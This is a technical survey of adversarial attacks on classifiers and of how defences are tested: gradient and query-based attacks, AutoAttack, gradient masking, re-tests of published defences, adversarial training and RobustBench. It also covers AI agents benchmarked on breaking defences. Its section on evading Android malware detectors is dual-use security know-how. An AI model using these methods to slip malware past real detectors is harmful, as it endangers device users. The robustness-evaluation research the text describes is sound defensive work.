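Besides the fixed step size, Croce and Hein blame the cross-entropy loss, which most developers use in training and most attackers had reused. To compute it, the network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, p. With two labels, the gradient of this loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the scores. If the correct label leads by 3, then p is 0.953 and the factor is 0.047, which is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the label the classifier gives to any input, but it raises the lead to 300 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻¹³⁰. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers in which networks usually run, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

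Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. A strong version of PGD reduced the model's accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% with a loss whose gradient does not fade.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the probabilities. It is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, or the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier grows more confident. Their attack looks for the smallest change by minimising

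‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, 0).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises the attacker for as long as the classifier is right. The constant c sets how large a change the attacker will accept to lower the margin. In the linear example, with c = 0.04 the minimum is at (0.56, 0.52), where the score is still 0.2. The attack fails because moving closer to the boundary would add more to the first term than it took from the second. With c = 0.12 the minimum is at (0.48, 0.56), the nearest point on the boundary.

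For a deep network nobody can calculate the right c in advance, so the attack tries a series of values and keeps the smallest change that worked. This requires a lot of computation. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations take 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c.

### Attacks that use only the scores

All the methods so far need access to the model itself to compute gradients. An outsider who can send inputs and read the scores can measure the gradient instead. In the linear example, raising x₁ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.32, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.28. The difference divided by 0.02 is 2, which is the first entry of the gradient. Two more queries, changing x₂ in the same way, give the second entry, −1.

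This takes two queries per number. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so one gradient would take 6,144 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. A method called SPSA gets a rough estimate from two queries by shifting all the numbers at once, each up or down at random, and comparing the two scores. The attacker averages several such estimates to reduce the noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested SPSA on the artificial task described earlier, for which the best direction of attack is known. In two settings, SPSA's changes had cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 with that direction, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 for PGD.

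*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of the same name that uses random search instead of gradient estimates. The attacker picks a random square patch of the image, changes its pixels by as much as the budget allows, and sends the result to the classifier. If the loss rises, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, they discard it and try another patch. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). The search succeeds where random noise seldom does because it builds on each change that raises the loss.

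A common limit for Square Attack is 5,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, the attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind. Because it never uses gradients, masking them does not stop it, and on some models it finds more adversarial examples than white-box attacks.

### Attacks that use only the label

Many systems return only a decision, without a score. An attacker can then start from an input that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and make it more like the original while keeping it out of the original's class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced an attack of this kind in 2018.

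In the linear example, the attacker might start at (0.2, 0.5), where the label is wrong, and search along the straight line to the original at (0.6, 0.5). The attacker repeatedly tests the midpoint and discards half of the line, which soon locates the boundary at (0.45, 0.5), 0.15 from the original. The attacker then tries small sideways moves, keeping those that shorten the distance and leave the label wrong, and so moves along the boundary to (0.48, 0.56), 0.134 from the original.

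Ten queries are enough to locate the boundary along a line to within a thousandth of the starting distance. Working out which way to move along the boundary takes many more when the input has thousands of dimensions, because each query reveals only which side of the boundary one point lies on. For a photograph, attacks of this type usually take thousands or tens of thousands of queries.

### Transfer from a surrogate

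An attacker who cannot query the target before the attack can run PGD on a surrogate model and submit the result. The surrogate can be a model the attacker trains or a public model made for the same task. This method takes only one query, the attack itself, and works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

Transferred examples are weaker than examples made for the target. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD classified 46% of images correctly under white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. Attackers have narrowed the gap by averaging gradients over past steps, which makes the examples depend less on details specific to the surrogate and more on features other models are likely to share. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that scaling each step by the accumulated gradients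 made examples transfer better than those of other gradient-based attacks on almost all the models tested.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, most papers that proposed a defence tested it with PGD or something weaker, using settings that the defence's own inventors had chosen. If a defence scored well, readers couldn't tell whether the classifier was strong or the attack was poor. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

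- *APGD with cross-entropy.* APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 steps.
- *APGD with a ratio loss.* This loss divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. The attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- *FAB.* This minimum-norm attack repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it, again for nine wrong labels.
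- *Square Attack.* It gets 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best input it has found. In the curved example, halving a step of 0.2 would stop the attack from alternating between 0 and 0.2. Across 43 models, the choice of loss made more difference than the adaptive step. The best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, APGD with the same loss left 54.0%, and APGD with the ratio loss left 48.5%.

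AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured for four CIFAR-10 models, each named after its paper's first author. Each of the four attacks had its worst failure on the Pang, Chan or Xiao model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
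| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

A tester who had used only APGD with cross-entropy would have ranked Pang's model far above Mądry's, although Pang's has no robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's model, while Square Attack, which uses the least information about the model, was the most effective there. Two attacks with similar success rates may also fool a model on different images. On another model, 33.6% of images survived the attack using the ratio loss and 31.2% survived FAB, but only 29.4% survived all four attacks.

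Fixed settings also made results comparable, since nobody had to tune the attack. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models in the study. For classifiers that make random choices while running, a variant of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step, because a single gradient could point in almost any direction. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an attack tailored to a particular defence can still find more adversarial examples.

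Current papers often add other attacks as checks. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a randomised classifier with that variant of AutoAttack, and also with PGD at 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, Square Attack on its own, and examples transferred from a surrogate. Each addition can expose a different fault. If accuracy is still dropping between 50 and 100 steps, the shorter runs stopped too early. If an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does, the gradients are probably misleading.

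### Adversarial examples that attacks miss

To measure how much attacks miss, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on ImageNet models. Each attack had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they used the smallest successful change that any attack found as the best available estimate of the true minimum.

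They then scored each attack by its optimality. Plot robust accuracy against the budget, and a stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner. Let B be the area under the curve for the combined records, A the area for the attack in question, and R the area if accuracy never fell at all over the same range of budgets. The optimality is

(R − A)/(R − B),

which is 1 for an attack that matches the record on every image and 0 for one that finds nothing in that range. For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%. A basic version that repeats the same step scored 94.6%, and the best form of APGD 97.6%. None of the top-ranked attacks kept its step size fixed.

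No attack reached 100% in any category, so each one missed smaller changes that others found. The best score for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%. The benchmark can only compare attacks with each other, so all of them may have missed even smaller changes.

The same attack can also perform very differently in different software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) highlights APGD for ℓ1 changes (which limit the sum of all the pixel changes) on CIFAR-10. It scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, ART. The first study had traced the gap to a default setting. ART restarts the search five times, while the other version runs it once, and the extra restarts used up the permitted passes before the search could try smaller budgets. A tester with no limit on passes would lose much less, so the 26% partly reflects the benchmark's rules. Other problems were unrelated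 to the rules. For example, some implementations crashed when they failed to find an adversarial starting point for one of the images.

If attacks miss different images, a tester needs to know which attacks to combine and how long to run each. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated this choice for a single budget, using AutoAttack's components. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, automated it for whole curves. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, all of which can target a chosen wrong label and five of which can restart from random points. Their procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack offers the largest gain in optimality per pass. They built the sets on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

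The number of passes AutoAttack makes varies with the model, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an adversarial example for that image. On the held-out models in ℓ2, it used between 372 and 7,006 passes per image.

With 12,000 passes, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 held-out models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new sets, because Scionis and colleagues estimated the smallest changes from the same pool of attacks they were combining. Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets doesn't depend on that estimate, and by that measure the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ2, with an average improvement of 1.5 points, and on 10 in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the most studied distance, they did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points.

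The largest gap in ℓ2 was on an ImageNet model that classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack had therefore missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 4.8% of the test images. The new sets contain only white-box attacks that use gradients and could badly overrate a model like Xiao's, where Square Attack did best, so a careful tester would run both AutoAttack and a new set.

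### Words and programs

An attacker can change a pixel's value by 0.01, but has to add, remove or replace whole words in a message. Language classifiers represent each word as a list of numbers, and gradients exist for those numbers, but most possible lists don't correspond to a word. Suppose the two numbers in the linear example represented a word. The attacker could use the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.6), only if a word had those coordinates. If the only suitable substitutes are at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), their scores are 0.3 and −0.2, so only the second causes a misclassification.

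The attacker therefore uses the gradient to rank the possible substitutes and then tries the most promising ones on the classifier. There are too many combinations to try them all. A message of 20 words with ten substitutes for each has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A greedy search tests the 200 single replacements, keeps the best and repeats, but it can miss pairs of replacements that only work together. The attacker also has to keep the meaning, which a distance between lists of numbers measures poorly. Attacks on text therefore usually use only synonyms or misspellings, and a person may still need to check the result.

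When the input is a program, the altered version must also still run and do its damage. Many Android malware detectors turn an app into a long list of ones and zeros that record features such as whether it asks for a certain permission or calls a certain system function. An attacker can easily find a change to the list that makes the detector classify the app as harmless. But there may be no working app that matches the altered list, and turning a 1 into a 0 may mean deleting the code that does the damage. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions from earlier work for a valid attack: the attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, it must look plausible when someone inspects it, and the changes must survive any processing before the detector sees the file.

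Attackers usually solve this by adding to the malware without removing anything from it, transplanting self-contained pieces of code cut from harmless apps. This limits the changes they can search through. If the attacker in the linear example could only raise numbers, they could not lower x₁ and would have to raise x₂ by 0.3 to reach the boundary, three times the change needed without the restriction.

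McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, to train a program to choose which pieces to add and when to submit the app to the detector. The program trained on a surrogate and then attacked detectors that returned only a label. They tested seven kinds of detector with three ways of describing an app, across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. Within a limit of 20 queries, 78.8% of the malware samples evaded detection, after 7.4 queries on average. When the surrogate differed from the target only in its training data, 96.6% evaded detection, after 3.6 queries on average.

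These query counts are far lower than the thousands that label-only attacks on photographs need, mainly because the program starts with what it learned on the surrogate. When the program chose among the available changes at random, 59.4% of the samples still evaded the detector, so learning accounts for about 19 points of the 78.8%. The researchers calculated each transplant's effect on the detector's list of features instead of building and running every altered app, so the results assume that the transplants leave the malware working.

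### From a weakness to a threat

Anyone with the classifier can check a successful laboratory attack by running the altered input. A confirmed attack proves that the weakness exists and that an attacker with the stated access and number of queries can find it. A failed attack proves much less. Pang's model appeared 89.5% robust under one attack but had no robustness under another.

Neither result is enough to predict whether anyone will attack a real system. White-box tests require a copy of the model, which most outsiders don't have. A researcher can easily run 5,000 queries, but an intruder standing in front of a camera at a door could not realistically do so. Even someone with the necessary access may still prefer to use a stolen password. Predicting real attacks requires evidence about deployed systems and the people who try to get past them.

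## Re-tests of defences that had been reported to work

The developer of a defence has to show that attacks fail against it, but an attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 test images without any attack, that another 60 have an adversarial example within the budget, and that the remaining 35 have none. Its true robust accuracy is 35%. An attack that finds adversarial examples for only 20 of the 60 gives a measured figure of 75%, and an attack that finds 50 gives 45%. No attack can push the figure below 35%, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, but an evaluator can't tell from the measurement alone how far apart the two are.

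The developer of a defence is at a disadvantage to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

A fair re-test stays within the limits that the developer claimed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ change but an ℓ2 change above 1.5 may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute that claim. Within the claimed limits, the tester should use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, because nobody can count on keeping a design secret. A developer may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace and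 the classifier's outputs don't reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the scores doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones.

### Gradient masking

Even rounding the input can mask a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before the earlier classifier computes its score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4. At (0.6, 0.5) the score is still 0.3. If the attacker raises x₁ to 0.61, the defence rounds it back to 0.6 and the score doesn't change. Other small changes have no effect either, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But rounding doesn't alter the earlier adversarial example, (0.4, 0.7), so its score is still −0.3 and the classifier still gets it wrong.

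Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which defences spoil gradients, with a remedy for each. Rounding causes a shattered gradient, one that is missing or wrong. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the score with the real defence but computes the gradient as if a smoother step had replaced it. Rounding to tenths moves a number by at most 0.05, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. The gradient is then (2, −1), just as it was without the defence, and one step of 0.2 reaches (0.4, 0.7). The attacker must still use the real defence to compute the score. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for both computations, some attacks became many times less effective and others failed completely.

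A defence can also make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so that the gradient is different every time. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel is +3 for half of the random choices and −1 for the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. An attacker who follows the sign of a single draw will go the wrong way half of the time and make no progress. Averaging ten draws before each step cuts the share of wrong steps to about 5%. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT), and it works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

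∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x)),

where t is the random transformation and t₁ to tₖ are the attacker's draws.

Other defences clean up the input over many steps before classifying it. The gradient has to pass back through every step, which can make it vanish or explode. Over 200 steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size, and one multiplied by 1.1 grows by a factor of about 190 million. Attackers can avoid this problem through reparameterisation. They find a smooth function h whose outputs the cleaning process g does not alter, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and search for a z that makes h(z) a successful adversarial example. The gradient then has to pass only through h and the classifier.

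### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector, which they tested first, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. One of them, which examined a network's inner layers, detected 99% of the examples made by simple attacks such as FGSM, but 81% of those made by the Carlini-Wagner attack, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

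To simulate an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the detector, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single function that gave this label the highest score whenever the detector flagged the input. They then ran their usual attack on this function, aiming for one of the ten real labels. One detector had caught 98% of attacks on digit images when the attacker was unaware of it. The adaptive attack evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

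Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits. This difference came from the dataset. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always 0, and the attacks changed those pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off, and rejected any input for which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that their search could not effectively reduce the loss they had chosen. They replaced it with the average loss over several fixed random choices of which units to switch off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make the attacker's task harder, since the average change on CIFAR-10 grew fivefold, but people still could not see the change.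 Had Carlini and Wagner stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the protection the detector gave.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adaptive attacks that evaded two combinations of detectors with small changes to the input. The combinations were not much harder to fool than the individual detectors, partly because examples made to evade one detector often evaded others too.

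### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018 many developers were testing with iterative attacks, and new defences seemed to resist them. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a mathematical guarantee of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the re-test broke six of these completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

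One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This encoding has no useful gradient. The developers combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker. The network had trained only against the developers' own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

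Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers dismissed attacking many of the random choices at once as "computationally impossible", and the classifier was still 32.8% accurate under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% using EOT, which needs only a sample of the choices at each step. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

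The partly broken defence used a generator, a network that produces images, to redraw each digit before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, so a perfect redrawing step would have left them unchanged. The defence's remaining robustness came from errors in the actual redrawing step, which altered these digits and often undid the attack. The researchers' best practical attack succeeded 45% of the time.

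The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and in the re-test neither performed worse than its developers had claimed. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Developers responded by adding adaptive attacks to their own tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them with attack methods that other researchers had already published. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for four of the thirteen.

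| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Developers' figure | After the re-test | Main fault in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 | Relied on misleading gradients and on transferred examples |
| Several networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient |
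| Several networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Attack stopped too early |
| Blending each input with other images | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 | Averaged failed attacks instead of gradients |

Existing attack methods were enough to break the networks trained to disagree. Their developers had measured 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and running 250 lowered it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, a different kind of attack to 5%, and repeating that attack to 0%.

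Without the blending defence, the network scored 42.5%. The developers' tests suggested that blending added about 15 percentage points. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of PGD, the gain shrank to 1.4 points.

One of the thirteen defences was a detector based on the idea that random noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Standard attacks do leave traces that such a detector can use. PGD tends to produce examples that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, while minimum-norm attacks stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues avoided leaving either trace by picking an ordinary image from another class and searching for a change that gave the attacked image almost the same scores as that image. They also averaged over the noise. The developers had reported that the detector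 caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none of the new adversarial examples, all of which fooled the classifier.

Another defence computed its scores from so few random draws that it mislabelled an unaltered digit 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

All the groups of developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the results do not give a failure rate for published defences in general. But they did not choose them by outcome, and all thirteen had passed review at a leading conference. A developer's own adaptive test, even a sincere one, was therefore poor evidence that a defence worked.

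### Signs of a faulty test

Some of these faults were visible in the developers' own figures. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for finding them. Much of it rests on the principle that an attacker with more power should never do worse:

- *A weak attack beats a strong one.* A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM, transferred examples or random search succeed where PGD fails, something is wrong with the PGD attack. Transferred examples had reduced the accuracy of the ones-and-zeros defence to 67%, well below the 80% left by its developers' white-box attack.
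- *A larger budget does not help enough.* The success rate should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. The error-correcting defence still scored nearly 40%, and its developers took the shape of the curve as evidence against gradient masking.
- *More steps help.* Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, but some defences have needed a million.
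- *Knowing about the defence does not help.* An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the blending defence because the two gave similar results.
- *The attack fails even with the defence switched off.* A tester can hold the random choices fixed or remove the protective parts. If the attack still fails on what should be an ordinary, vulnerable classifier, the tester needs to repair the attack first.

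Testers should make these comparisons image by image as well as on average. If a gradient-free attack breaks ten images that PGD could not, testers should check for gradient masking on those ten, even if PGD has the higher success rate overall. The developer of a malware classifier may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist blindly, because a defence can pass every check and still be useless. They also note that some of the strongest defences, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not meet every item. In 2019 they counted about one re-testing paper for every ten papers that proposed a defence, so many published figures were based only on the developers' own attacks.

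### Re-tests by AI agents

Re-tests would take much less work if software could break defences on its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML, measured how well AI agents based on language models could do this. An earlier preprint of the same title (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set, which contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images, keeping the changes within a standard limit. The preprint counted an attack as successful if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

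In the ICML version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the textbook-style defences but only 37% of those in real research code. Success on the textbook-style defences poorly predicted success on the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Opus 4 broke similar shares of the textbook-style defences (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones and Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%.

The preprint's best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22. It made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. A defence may therefore survive an agent's attack because its code is outdated.

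These early figures come from models that newer ones have since replaced, but they already qualify the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The models could have seen published successful attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. In the preprint, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which any developer who wants a first outside check before publishing can afford.

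### Canaries planted during training

An average over ordinary test images can hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* proposes a way to search for weak spots deliberately. Before training, the auditor picks a small share of the training images, such as 1%, that seem to lie close to a decision boundary, and gives each of these "canaries" the most likely wrong label. After training, the auditor takes the canaries whose wrong label the network has learned and searches for a change to each, within the budget, that makes the network predict the true label.

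In a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the search restored the true label of 91.1% of the learned canaries at a budget of 8/255, and 61.1% at half that budget. An ordinary targeted attack at the full budget succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. Networks trained with two other forms of adversarial training had recovery rates of 88.6% and 64.3%, although the robust accuracies of all three networks were within 3 percentage points of one another.

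The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is less alarming than it looks because the two figures measure different things. A canary's label contradicts what the network has learned from similar images, and the search pushes the network's answer back towards the correct label. A network that switches easily from the false label to the correct one may be behaving well, so the recovery rate does not predict how often an attacker could fool it on ordinary images. Recovery rates are also hard to compare between networks. The network with a rate of 64.3% had learned 98% of its canaries, while the one with a rate of 91.1% had learned 67%, so the two rates cover different selections of images.

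The audit gives clearer evidence of where protection is weak. In one type of network with a mathematical guarantee, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.061 around canaries and 0.449 around ordinary images. The search found no change that violated a guarantee.

### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

Some developers now train their defences against adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold so that the system would reject about 5% of ordinary images.

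They then attacked the complete system on three image datasets, using only examples that already fooled the classifier. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, between 51% and 58% of the examples got past the verifier. The verifier was a partial success, since adaptive attacks had beaten most 2017 detectors almost every time. With ℓ2 changes, which the verifier had not been trained on, 38% of the examples got past it on one dataset and about 95% on the other two.

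The ℓ∞ result may also be too favourable. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three attacks, whose results agreed to within about a point on each dataset, but all three finished with gradient steps against the verifier. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. An independent re-test could start with an attack that uses no gradients.

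## Benchmarks of classifiers trained to be robust

Both defences that held up in the 2018 re-test by Athalye and colleagues used adversarial training. Developers have since refined the method many times, and variants of it still lead the public rankings of robust image classifiers.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every example:

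min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training examples. The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget attack described earlier. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, a common choice is ten steps of 2/255.

In each training step, the program holds the classifier's weights fixed while it alters a batch of images to fool the classifier. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The new weights have new weaknesses, so the program has to work out the alterations for the next batch from scratch.

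The linear classifier from earlier, with score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, shows how adversarial training differs from ordinary training. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker moved its input from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.7), and the score fell from 0.3 to −0.3. If the loss is the negative of the score and the constant −0.4 stays fixed, a training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, because the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input. If that multiple is 0.5, an ordinary step on (0.6, 0.5) changes the weights from (2, −1) to (2.3, −0.75). An adversarial step from the same starting weights uses (0.4, 0.7) and produces (2.2, −0.65).

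After the ordinary step, the input scores 0.605 unaltered and −0.005 under attack. After the adversarial step, it scores 0.595 and 0.025. The adversarial step raised the unaltered input's score slightly less, but only that step made the classifier correct under attack.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated the extra computation, using one forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one to compute the scores and two to compute the gradient for the weights. Ten attack steps take about 20, because each needs one unit for a forward pass and about one for the gradient for the image alone. The rest of their recipe takes another seven, partly because it also runs the network on the unaltered images. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as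 an ordinary step.

Their recipe uses TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues designed to balance the two kinds of accuracy. It adds the classification loss on the unaltered image to a penalty, weighted by a factor β, for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered versions.

### How RobustBench makes models comparable

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes the test images, the budget and the attack. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The organisers themselves run AutoAttack on submitted models, so a developer cannot choose a weak attack.

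Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from their benchmark if they have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack tests such classifiers reliably. AutoAttack warns the tester if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. This happened with Xiao's model, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times.

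Any measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, so the RobustBench leaderboard also records the lowest figure that any attack has produced, and this affects which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard ranks that model second because an attack using BPDA reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

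The top-ranked network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-ranked model is the same network with an added step, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its activations. The step seemed to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the BPDA attack eliminated the entire gain. RobustBench similarly lowered the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%.

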